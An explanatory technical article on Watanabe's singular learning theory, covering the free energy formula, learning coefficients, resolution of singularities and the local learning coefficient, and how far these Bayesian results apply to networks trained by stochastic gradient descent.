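# Applying Bayesian singular learning theory to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent

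## Two ways of learning from data: the Bayesian posterior and gradient descent

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian inference behaves as the amount of data grows in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory since the late 1990s. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has used it to study how networks acquire internal structure during training, a programme they call developmental interpretability.

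Watanabe's theorems are about the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all the settings a model's parameters could take. Engineers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the parameters, rather than by computing a posterior. The theorems therefore don't directly cover networks trained by SGD, although the two procedures share a loss function.

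### A network as a statistical model

A neural network is a function f(x, w) that turns an input x, such as an image, into an output. Its behaviour depends on a long list w of adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights. Statistics applies once the output stands for a probability distribution over possible answers, p(y | x, w). For regression, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, assume that y equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the output has M coordinates, then

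−log p(y | x, w) = ½‖y − f(x, w)‖² + (M/2) log 2π.

The last term does not depend on w. Minimising the squared error is therefore the same thing as maximising the likelihood of the data.

Classifiers and language models need no assumption about noise, because the network already outputs a probability for each class or each possible next word. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. This too is a negative log-likelihood, so one notation covers both cases:

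L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w), the empirical loss, an average over the n training examples;

L(w) = −E[log p(y | x, w)], the population loss, an average over the true distribution of the data.

For any fixed w, the empirical loss L_n(w) equals the population loss L(w) on average over datasets. After training, w depends on the examples used to compute L_n, so L_n(w) is usually lower than L(w). The distinction matters because singular learning theory concerns the geometry of L, but only L_n can be computed from a real dataset. Murfet stressed to Filan that the geometry is that of L in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*.

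### The posterior and the free energy

A Bayesian begins with a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters fixed before seeing any data. If the examples are independent, the probability of the whole dataset under w is exp(−n L_n(w)), and Bayes's rule gives the posterior:

p(w | data) = φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) / Z_n, with Z_n = ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw.

The normalising constant Z_n is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. It equals the total log loss from predicting each example in turn from the ones before it, averaging over the posterior each time. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the version in expectation, where the average increase in free energy from one more example equals the average loss on that example.

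A region of parameter space has its own free energy, computed by restricting the integral to that region. If one region's free energy is 3 lower than another's, its posterior probability is e³, or about 20, times as large. Suppose, for example, that a wide region has a thousandth of the prior probability and a narrow one has a billionth, and that the loss L_n is nearly constant within each region but 0.01 lower in the narrow one. Each region's free energy is then approximately n L_n minus the logarithm of its share of the prior. Compared with the wide region, the narrow region's free energy is higher by log(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 because of its smaller prior share and lower by 0.01n because of its better fit. The wide region therefore has the higher posterior probability below about 1,380 examples, but at 2,000 examples the narrow region's is several hundred times higher.

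For a Bayesian, "learning" means this shift of probability as n grows. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the same definition. The definition does not involve training time, because a given dataset has one posterior, regardless of the order of the examples.

A variant called the tempered posterior replaces exp(−n L_n(w)) with exp(−nβ L_n(w)), where β is the inverse temperature. It equals the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary posterior at β = 1, and as β grows without limit it concentrates on the parameters that best fit the training data. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) uses β = 1/log n, at which the average of n L_n over the tempered posterior, called the WBIC, approximates the free energy. With a million examples, this β is about 0.07, so the data have about as much weight as 72,000 examples would at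 β = 1.

### What SGD does instead

SGD starts from one random setting of the parameters. At each step it draws a small random batch of training examples, the minibatch, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, and moves against it:

w ← w − η ∇L_batch(w).

The number η is the learning rate. The minibatch gradient equals the gradient of L_n on average, but each one differs from it by a random amount. This makes the path of the parameters noisy, and more so with a larger learning rate or a smaller batch. Training stops when the computing budget runs out or when the loss on held-out examples stops falling (early stopping), often well before the gradient of L_n reaches zero. Each run produces one parameter setting, and a second run from another random start will generally produce a different one.

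Gradient descent has no explicit prior, although the random start and the common penalty on large weights partly serve as one. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) similarly describes practitioners as running a stochastic local search for minimisers of an empirical loss on a fixed sample, without Bayesian updating.

"Learning" also means different things in the two cases, since the Bayesian posterior changes as the number of samples n grows, while SGD 's network changes as the number of training steps grows. The dataset is usually fixed during SGD, though a network trained on each example only once does accumulate data as it trains. Qualitative changes in the posterior as n increases may have counterparts along the training path. Murfet told Filan that one might predict this if the two processes are similar enough, but that the prediction has to be checked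 by experiment and no rigorous argument yet justifies it.

### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere; otherwise it is singular. The Fisher information measures how much the distribution p(y | x, w) changes when w moves slightly in each direction. Where the matrix is not invertible, w can move in some direction without changing the distribution to first order.

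The definition needs both conditions. In the model y = a³x + noise, every value of a gives a different function, but the model is singular because the derivative of a³, and with it the Fisher information, is zero at a = 0. Watanabe also applies the terms "regular" and "singular" to a model paired with a particular truth. The truth can affect how degenerate the minimum is. If the truth is y = x, this cubic model has a unique minimum with ordinary quadratic curvature, and the pair is regular. If the truth is y = 0, the excess loss around the minimum is proportional to a⁶, which is far flatter than a quadratic, and the pair is singular.

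A model with two parameters comes closer to a neural network:

y = abx + noise.

It is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, without a nonlinearity. In *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages*, da Silva, Adnan and colleagues (2026) work out its Fisher information matrix. Up to a constant factor, the matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 at every parameter. Away from the origin, the only direction of change that has no effect to first order is along the curve where ab is constant. At the origin, the whole matrix is zero.

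Now let the true function be y = 0. The solutions are the points where ab = 0, which form a cross made up of the two coordinate axes. Away from the centre, the parameters can move along one axis without changing the function. At the centre, they can move along either axis but not both at once, because ab would no longer be zero. If the noise and inputs have variance 1, the population loss exceeds its minimum by ½a²b². The cross has no single tangent line at its centre, and no change of coordinates can turn the loss there into a quadratic bowl.

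The cross also has far more room around it than the bottom of a bowl does. Within the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the points with a² + b² ≤ 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.0003. The points with a²b² ≤ 0.0001 cover about 0.22, about 700 times as much. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the area in the bowl falls in proportion to ε. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the area around the cross falls only like ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). The exponent of ε, 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the cross, is the learning coefficient. Watanabe's formula for the free energy uses this coefficient where the classical formula uses half the number of parameters.

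The same example shows that SGD and the posterior can give different results. With a uniform prior on the square, and L in place of L_n for simplicity, the posterior gathers around the centre of the cross as n grows, though very slowly. At a million examples, the small box where a and b both lie within 0.1 of zero holds about 39% of the probability, although it makes up only 1% of the square. Gradient descent on L with tiny steps keeps a² − b² constant, so from the start (0.8, 0.6) it moves to about (0.53, 0), on an arm of the cross, and stays there.

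With minibatches, each SGD step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g², where g is the minibatch average of (y − abx)x. Noisy data keep g away from zero, so a² − b² decays and the path drifts along the arm towards the centre. With η = 0.01 and one example per batch, a² − b² takes around 7,000 steps to halve. In this model, then, SGD drifts towards the place where the posterior concentrates, but its speed depends on the learning rate, which does not appear in the posterior. After a thousand steps, there would be almost no visible drift.

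Real networks are singular for related reasons. Many use the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the function the network computes. Murfet and colleagues use this symmetry to show that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher information is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Murfet told Filan that he finds such generic symmetries rather dull. They are present everywhere, so they don't distinguish one solution from another. The interesting part of the theory concerns degeneracy that differs between solutions, as it does between an arm of the cross and its centre.

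### How the theory reached deep learning

Watanabe set out the theory in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. He considered small neural networks from early on, but deep learning research made little use of the work until Murfet and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne, argued for it in a 2020 paper (later cited as Wei et al., 2022). Their list of open problems begins with the relation between SGD and the posterior. Edmund Lau, Murfet and Susan Wei then defined the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the same exponent for the parameters near one chosen local minimum, and gave a method for estimating it in networks too large for exact calculation. The Melbourne group and Timaeus, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2023, have since built developmental interpretability around the LLC.

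Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, describes the aim of that programme as understanding how computational structure develops while SGD trains a network, by tracking changes in the local geometry of the loss. Levine explains that people concerned with AI safety care about this because two networks can fit the same training data through different internal mechanisms and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Testing them on data from the training distribution will not reveal the difference. If the geometry around a solution carries information about its mechanism, measuring that geometry during training might show when a mechanism forms and what kind it is.

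Some experiments support the hope that Bayesian singular learning theory applies to networks trained by SGD. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the working proposal, which is to treat the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model, and cites several empirical papers in support. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* still calls the link between the theory and stagewise training by SGD conjectural. Levine describes the results on developmental stages as preliminary and mostly confined to small networks.

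Between Watanabe's theorems and a number measured on a trained network there are four steps:

- From the posterior to SGD. The theorems describe a distribution over parameters, whereas training follows one path, and no general proof shows that the path ends where the distribution puts its weight.
- From a minimum to a checkpoint. The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum of the population loss. A checkpoint, meaning the parameters saved at some moment of training, is often not at one.
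- From infinite to finite data. The formulas hold in the limit of large n, and at any real n the terms they leave undetermined could hide the predicted effect.
- From an exact expectation to a sampler. Estimating the LLC calls for an average over a tempered posterior, which researchers approximate with a short run of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds Gaussian noise to minibatch gradient steps.

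## What Watanabe's theorems state and what they assume

### Volume near the best parameters

Watanabe's results concern the excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), where w₀ is a parameter that minimises the population loss. K is zero at every best parameter and positive everywhere else. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set where K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

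where c is a positive constant. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, take this law as the definition of the learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m. λ is always a positive rational number, and m is a whole number between 1 and d, the number of parameters. Many papers use the name from algebraic geometry for λ, the real log canonical threshold or RLCT.

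The low-loss set of the quadratic bowl K = w₁² + w₂² is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

For K = w₁²w₂⁴, on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, K < ε means |w₁| < √ε / w₂². Every w₁ qualifies when |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), and the allowed range of w₁ narrows as |w₂| grows beyond that. The area where K < ε is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the area of the disc shrinks by a factor of 10,000, but this area falls only from 0.76 to 0.08.

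Furman and Lau also interpret λ in terms of bits. The quantity −log₂ V(ε) is, up to a constant, the number of bits needed to pick out the low-loss set from the whole parameter space. Halving a small ε raises this number by about λ, which is one bit for the disc and a quarter of a bit for the second example.

The zeros of w₁²w₂⁴ form a cross, like those of the loss a²b² in the one-unit linear network. K grows as the square of the distance from the line w₁ = 0 and as the fourth power of the distance from the line w₂ = 0. Because K is flatter around w₂ = 0, nearly all the volume where K is small lies near that line, which determines λ. The loss a²b² grows quadratically away from both lines, so λ = 1/2, and their intersection adds the logarithmic factor, so m = 2.

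Watanabe lists rules that give these values without integration. If K is a sum of functions of separate parameters, its coefficient is the sum of their coefficients. If K is a product of such functions, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. For example, w² has coefficient 1/2 and w⁴ has coefficient 1/4, so w₁² + w₂² has coefficient 1 and w₁²w₂⁴ has coefficient 1/4. A quadratic bowl in d parameters has coefficient d/2, as does every regular model with d parameters.

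The learning coefficient at a minimum in the interior of the parameter space is at most d/2 if the prior is positive there. Near such a minimum, a smooth loss lies below some quadratic bowl, so its low-loss region has at least as much volume as the bowl's.

### Resolution of singularities

Watanabe derives the volume law from the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior density. For w₁²w₂⁴ on the square, with φ replaced by 1, the integral splits into two one-dimensional ones and equals 4 / ((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). This expression becomes infinite at z = −1/2 and z = −1/4, its poles. In general the largest pole sits at −λ, and its order is m. For a²b² the zeta function is 4 / (2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −1/2.

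The pole marks the point where the integral first diverges. A negative power of K is very large near the best parameters, so the integral stays finite only if little volume lies there. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) defines the coefficient as the upper limit of the exponents s for which K^(−s) has a finite integral. Watanabe recovers the volume from the pole by writing ζ(z) as the integral of t^z against v(t), the density of parameters at which K equals t. A pole of order m at −λ corresponds to a term t^(λ−1)(−log t)^(m−1) in v(t). Integrating that term from 0 to ε gives the volume law.

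These calculations were easy because K was a monomial, a single product of powers. The excess loss of a real model rarely is. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a suitable change of coordinates turns any analytic function into monomials. (A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series.) The new coordinates u come in overlapping patches, called charts, with a map w = g(u) back to the parameters. In each chart

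K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

Here |g′(u)| is the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks volume, b(u) is positive, and the k's and h's are non-negative whole numbers. Once K has this form, the zeta function splits as before, and its poles give the rule

λ = min (h_j + 1) / (2k_j),

where the minimum runs over all charts and all coordinates with k_j > 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum in one chart. Different resolutions of the same K give the same λ and m.

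The quadratic bowl is a simple example of the method. Here K = w₁² + w₂² is a sum rather than a monomial, so we change variables. Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ gives K = u₁²(1 + u₂²). The bracket is never zero, so rescaling u₁ removes it and leaves a monomial with k₁ = 1. The map scales area by the factor |u₁|, which gives h₁ = 1. The rule then gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the disc calculation. A second chart, with w₁ and w₂ exchanged, covers the directions the first misses and gives the same value.

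Watanabe works through a small neural network with three weights, for which K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. His resolution needs four charts. One chart keeps a and b and replaces c with s, where c = ab(bs − 1). Then ab + c = ab²s, so K = a²b⁴(s² + 1), and the volume factor is |ab²|. The coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No chart gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

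Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara point out in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) that computing one is generally impractical. They give what they believe is the first algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables. Researchers have otherwise derived exact results model by model, including for some mixture models, Bayesian networks, three-layer networks and deep linear networks. Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet calculated λ for a deep nonlinear network.

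### From volume to free energy

The free energy depends on the integral of exp(−n L_n(w)) over the prior. Suppose first that there is no sampling noise, so that K stands in for its empirical version, and that K = w^(2k) for one parameter between −1 and 1. Substituting t = n w^(2k) gives

∫ exp(−n w^(2k)) dw ≈ n^(−1/(2k)) · (1/k) ∫ t^(1/(2k) − 1) e^(−t) dt.

The integral on the right, from 0 to infinity, does not depend on n, so the negative logarithm of the whole expression is (1/(2k)) log n plus a constant. The learning coefficient is 1/(2k). If the integral includes the volume factor |w|^h, the same substitution changes the logarithmic term to ((h + 1)/(2k)) log n.

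With several coordinates, the smallest ratio determines the power of n. For w₁²w₂⁴ the integral is close to 7.25 n^(−1/4), and for the bowl it is π/n. At a million examples, these are about 0.23 and 0.000003, so the first is roughly 70,000 times larger. For a²b², where the two coordinates have equal ratios, the integral falls like n^(−1/2) log n. The log n factor lowers the free energy by log log n.

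A real posterior uses the empirical loss. Let f(x, w) = log p(x | w₀) − log p(x | w) be the log-likelihood ratio for one example, written here with x for the whole example. Its average over the true distribution is K(w), and its average over the n examples, K_n(w), equals L_n(w) − L_n(w₀). Watanabe separates the signal from the noise by writing

n K_n(w) = n K(w) − √(n K(w)) ξ_n(w),

where the random function ξ_n has mean zero. This looks harmless, but ξ_n is an average of terms with √K in the denominator, and it takes the form 0/0 at exactly the parameters that matter most.

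The resolution solves this problem too. In the coordinates u, and under a condition on the variance of f, the factor that makes K vanish also divides f. After the division, ξ_n is well defined everywhere and converges to a Gaussian random function as n grows. Setting t = nK turns the exponent −nK_n into −t + √t ξ_n, which no longer contains n apart from the noise term's own convergence. All the growth with n now comes from the volume available at each value of t, which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The noise changes only a factor of bounded size. The result is the free energy formula:

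F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1).

O_P(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. Approximations that stop at the log n terms therefore differ from the true free energy by an amount of constant order, as *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes.

For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the classical one behind the Bayesian information criterion, with a penalty of (d/2) log n. For the three-weight network with a million examples, the classical penalty would be 20.7, while the correct one is 10.4. Ignoring constants, the classical formula would understate the probability of the data by a factor of about 30,000.

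The term n L_n(w₀) grows much faster than log n, so the learning coefficient affects the comparison between two regions mainly when their losses are nearly equal. If their coefficients are also equal, the comparison depends on the constant. Pepin Lehalleur notes that in a regular model the constant has an explicit formula in terms of the curvature at the minimum and the prior density there, but in a singular model it depends on a resolution, which is rarely available.

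From the same analysis Watanabe obtains a second result, that the average excess loss of Bayesian predictions is about λ/n.

### The conditions that neural networks mostly meet

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) list the theory's hypotheses in *The Local Learning Coefficient* and describe them as sufficient but not necessary. Several cause little trouble for neural networks.

The theorems assume that the parameter space is compact (closed and bounded), that analytic functions define its boundary, and that some best parameter lies in its interior. A network's weights have no built-in limit, but a large ball contains all the values that training visits. The last assumption can fail when a classifier separates the classes perfectly, because scaling up its last layer then always lowers the cross-entropy, so the best parameters in any ball lie on its surface.

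The model and the true distribution must also have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same outcomes. Gaussian noise and the usual softmax output give every outcome positive probability, which keeps the log-likelihood ratio finite. Strictly, the supports still differ if some outcomes never occur in reality.

The prior must be positive at the best parameters. A Gaussian prior is positive everywhere, and its width changes only the constant in the formula. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice built from the Fisher information, can fail this condition because it is zero at singularities. Watanabe shows that with this prior a singular model has λ of at least d/2, so the advantage of the flat regions disappears.

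The assumption that examples are independent is harder to defend for language models, because neighbouring words in a text depend on each other, whereas randomly chosen photographs are plausibly independent. The proof uses independence to show that ξ_n converges to a Gaussian function, a step that is a form of the central limit theorem. One can treat each document as a single example, but n is then the number of documents instead of words, so log n is smaller. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe extending Watanabe's results beyond independent, identically distributed data as an open research direction.

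### Networks with ReLU units

The log-likelihood ratio must be an analytic function of the parameters, since Hironaka's theorem applies to analytic functions. Networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid meet this condition. ReLU has a kink at zero, which averaging over inputs softens but does not remove.

Consider a network with one adjustable bias, y = ReLU(x − w) + noise. Let the true value be w = 0, the noise have variance 1, and x be uniform between −1 and 1. A short integration gives

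K(w) = ¼(w² − ⅔w³) for w ≥ 0, and K(w) = ¼(w² − ⅓w³) for w < 0.

The third derivative of K jumps from −1/2 to −1 at w = 0, so K is not analytic at its minimum. The volume law still holds with λ = 1/2, because K lies between w²/8 and w²/2 near zero and V(ε) therefore shrinks like √ε.

Watanabe's theory still applies to cases like this one, where K is an analytic function (here w²) multiplied by a positive function that need not be analytic. The difficulty is showing that the loss of a larger ReLU network has this form. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that with piecewise analytic activations the training loss is analytic on a "big enough" set. This does not determine the learning coefficient λ, which depends on the minima, because the minima can lie outside that set, as w = 0 does above. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning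 theory* (2025) treats three-layer ReLU networks more directly, by dividing the input space into regions according to which units are active.

A weaker theorem does not assume analyticity. As Pepin Lehalleur explains, the posterior probability of any region falls roughly like exp(−n K_min), where K_min is the smallest excess loss in the region. This holds for ReLU networks under mild conditions, but it does not distinguish between regions that all contain a best parameter, which are the regions λ is used to compare.

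Experiments on ReLU networks give mixed evidence. Murfet and colleagues concede that it is strictly incorrect to speak of the RLCT of a ReLU network, but they estimated one for small ReLU networks using a predicted linear relation between the average loss under the tempered posterior and the temperature 1/β. The line fitted well, with R² of about 0.98 to 0.99, and the estimates were close to those for networks with SiLU, an analytic function that resembles ReLU. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves a theorem about the learning coefficient near a single parameter for analytic losses, then tests it on ReLU networks with one and five hidden layers, but the results do not clearly support it. The test relied on sampled estimates, so both the sampler and the kink in ReLU may have contributed to this.

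Pepin Lehalleur thinks a rigorous theory for such networks could be built with the geometry of piecewise analytic functions, though the work looks daunting. In practice, he says, people treat everything as close enough to analytic, and this seems to work.

### Relatively finite variance

The condition that lets the resolution tame the noise is relatively finite variance. It requires a constant C such that, for every w,

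E[f(x, w)²] ≤ C · K(w).

This condition requires a parameter with nearly the best loss to give each typical example nearly the same probability as the best parameter does. Without it, two parameters could have almost equal average losses but very different losses on individual examples, and the choice of training examples would strongly affect the posterior.

The condition holds if the truth is realisable, meaning that some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly. K is then the relative entropy between two nearby distributions, which is about half the average of f². The condition also holds if the minimum is unique and has ordinary quadratic curvature. Watanabe warns that it fails in general when the truth is unrealisable and the minimum is singular, which is likely for a network trained on photographs or text. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is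 for their experiments on real data. It holds by construction in the experiments where they generate the labels with a target network of the same design.

In *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, Watanabe (2010) constructs a one-parameter example in which the renormalizable condition fails. The data come from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin. The model is the same Gaussian with its centre on the curve (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance from the origin to this centre is 1 + a⁴, so near a = 0 the curve almost follows a circle around the true centre. Moving along the curve from a = 0 changes the model's distribution by an amount proportional to a², while the loss rises only by a⁴/2. The ratio of E[f²] to K therefore grows without limit as a approaches zero.

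In this model the random term in the exponent has size √n·|a|, while the term that pulls a towards zero is n a⁴/2. They balance when a is about n^(−1/6), where both have size n^(1/3). Watanabe accordingly finds that the excess loss falls like n^(−2/3) rather than 1/n. The same balance lowers the free energy by a random amount of order n^(1/3). With a million examples, n^(1/3) is 100, while λ log n, with λ = 1/4, is about 3.5.

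Relatively finite variance also fails if two best parameters give different distributions. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, give an example with a single sigmoid unit, σ(ax + b). The true function rises, stays flat and then falls, symmetrically about x = 0. One unit can match the rise or the fall but not both. The best parameters (a, b) are (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71), which give mirror-image functions with equal population loss.

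On any finite dataset, one of the two functions fits better by chance. The gap in total log-likelihood is typically of order √n, and the posterior favours whichever function has the advantage. Nagayasu and Watanabe show that the average free energy is then

E[F_n] = n L(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

The constant μ is proportional to the standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio between the two functions. The quantities λ̂ and m̂ are averages over the competing optima, with each optimum weighted by its chance of fitting best. With a million examples, √n is 1,000 and log n is about 13.8, so the √n term outweighs the learning-coefficient term unless μ is very small.

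Exchanging two hidden units in a network does not cause this problem, because the parameters before and after the exchange compute the same function. Two different functions have exactly equal population losses only by coincidence or because of a symmetry in the data, such as the mirror symmetry in this example. If their population losses differ by a small amount δ, the effect is similar until n is well above 1/δ², when the difference in total loss, nδ, exceeds the random gap.

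The original formula still holds within each part of the parameter space that contains only one best distribution, provided that relatively finite variance holds there. Nagayasu and Watanabe rely on this in their proof, applying Watanabe's theorem to each part and then adding the marginal likelihoods. The volume law needs even weaker assumptions, because K does not depend on the sample. In the curved Gaussian model, λ = 1/4 correctly describes how the low-loss set shrinks, even though (1/4) log n is no longer the main correction to the free energy.

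## The local learning coefficient of a single minimum

Watanabe's learning coefficient λ is a property of a whole model and its data distribution. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, have the same λ even if training gave them very different parameters. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, points out that equally good parameters can have different coefficients, and that λ is the smallest of them. A single very degenerate solution can therefore determine λ for the model, even if training never comes near it.

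The problem appears in a tiny network that multiplies its input by a, squares the result and multiplies that by b, so that y = ba²x² + noise. If the true function is y = 0, the excess loss is proportional to b²a⁴, which is the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴ with w₁ = b and w₂ = a. Every point with a = 0 or b = 0 is a best parameter. Near a point with b = 0 and a ≠ 0, the factor a⁴ is almost constant, so the loss grows like b² and the coefficient is 1/2. Near any point with a = 0, the coefficient is 1/4. The model's λ is 1/4, which is the wrong value for every network on the line b = 0 except at the origin.

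The value also depends on the true function. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) finds that, for this network, λ is 1/2 whenever the true function is y = cx² with c ≠ 0. The solutions then form the smooth curve ba² = c, whose points are all equally degenerate.

### Restricting the volume to a ball

Lau and colleagues circulated a local version of the coefficient as a preprint in 2023 and published it at AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference, in 2025. They start from a local minimum w* of the population loss and draw a closed ball B around it, small enough that no point in B has a lower loss. V(ε) is now the volume of the points in B whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. It follows the same volume law as before, with an exponent λ(w*), the local learning coefficient (LLC), and a local multiplicity m(w*). Watanabe's argument,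 applied to the ball instead of the whole parameter space, then gives the ball's free energy:

F_n(B) = n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O_P(1).

Lau and colleagues attach three conditions to this formula, besides the general ones on analyticity and the prior.

**w\* must be a local minimum of the population loss L, not just of the training loss L_n.** In the tiny network with true function zero, the best fit to a finite noisy dataset is y = ĉx² for some small ĉ that is almost never exactly zero. The minima of L_n therefore lie on the smooth curve ba² = ĉ, where L_n has coefficient 1/2 and L has no minimum. Sampling noise has replaced the two crossing lines of minima of L with this curve, so the coefficient 1/4 no longer appears. In practice, Lau and colleagues use the trained parameter in place of w*, although it may not be a minimum of L.

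**The ball must contain no equally good point that is more degenerate than w\*.** If w\* is at b = 0, a = 1/2, the equally good points in a ball of radius 1/4 all lie on the line b = 0, and the exponent is 1/2. A ball of radius 1 also contains part of the line a = 0, which lowers the exponent to 1/4. If the tolerance falls by a factor of 10,000, the low-loss area falls by a factor of about 100 in the small ball but only about 10 in the large one.

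A small enough ball always meets this condition. Let K be the excess loss. If the integral of K^(−s) over a ball around w* is finite, so is the integral over any smaller ball inside it, so minima very close to w* cannot have a smaller coefficient than w*. Graziani also uses the fact that the local value is the same for all sufficiently small neighbourhoods. However, the theory gives no general formula for the required radius, and in a large network a more degenerate solution could be very close to w*.

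**Relatively finite variance holds in the ball.** This condition concerns the log-likelihood ratio between each w in B and w*. A local minimum with a higher loss than the best parameters does not reproduce the true distribution, so the condition can fail there even if other parameters in the model do reproduce it. As with the global coefficient, the volume law does not need this condition.

### The cost of halving the error

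The coefficient can still be read in bits within the ball. For a network with an LLC of 1,000, each further halving of the tolerated error would add about 1,000 bits to the number needed to pick out the low-loss set.

This reading leaves out the multiplicity m, which changes the number of bits needed at any realistic tolerance ε. For the loss a²b² with a and b each between −1 and 1, where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, halving ε from 10⁻⁶ takes about 0.44 bits. This number approaches half a bit only slowly as ε shrinks.

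### Parameter count, curvature and flatness

The LLC is at most d/2, where d is the number of parameters. This bound is the same at every minimum, so it cannot be used to distinguish one solution from another.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, carries more information. Its rank r is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves quadratically. A standard change of coordinates splits the excess loss near w* into a quadratic in r coordinates and a function g of the other d − r, where g has no quadratic part. The LLC is then r/2 plus the coefficient of g. Since w* is a minimum, g has no cubic part either, so it grows at most like a fourth power and contributes at most 1/4 per direction. Therefore

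r/2 ≤ λ(w*) ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) say in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* that the Hessian gives only a lower bound on the LLC. The LLC equals this bound when the loss is completely flat along the directions in the Hessian's null space. Otherwise, it depends on higher derivatives. For example, a²b² and a⁴b² both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their coefficients there are 1/2 and 1/4.

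Kurumadani derives the exact local learning coefficient for one class of isolated minima. If the log-likelihood ratio first changes at order k in the d − r degenerate directions, and the leading terms satisfy an independence condition, then λ(w*) = ½(r + (d − r)/k). Each of the r quadratic directions counts as a full parameter, and each degenerate direction counts as 1/k of a parameter. For w₁² + w₂⁴, where r = 1 and k = 2, this gives 3/4.

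Some singularities do not affect the local learning coefficient. Graziani shows that when separate regions of parameter space produce the same function, the set of functions a polynomial network can represent may cross itself without lowering the coefficient. Each region is regular on its own, and only a drop in rank at some parameter lowers the coefficient.

Another common measure of flatness is log det H, the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. In a regular model, ½ log det H is part of the constant term in the free energy, so it can distinguish two minima that have the same LLC. In a singular model, a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the eigenvalues, but the result then depends heavily on that constant. With 1,000 zero eigenvalues, reducing the constant from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers ½ log det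 H by about 3,450.

A measure inspired by PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's error on new data, adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to w* and averages the increase in training loss. For small σ this is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. The noise spreads equally in all directions, whereas the low-loss region of a singular model can be long in some directions and thin in others. The average increase is 3σ⁶ for w₁²w₂⁴ and 30σ⁶ for w₁⁶ + w₂⁶, so both grow like σ⁶, although their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/3. Lau and colleagues' LLC estimator also averages the increase in loss near w*, but over a tempered posterior, whose shape follows the loss.

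### Changes of variables

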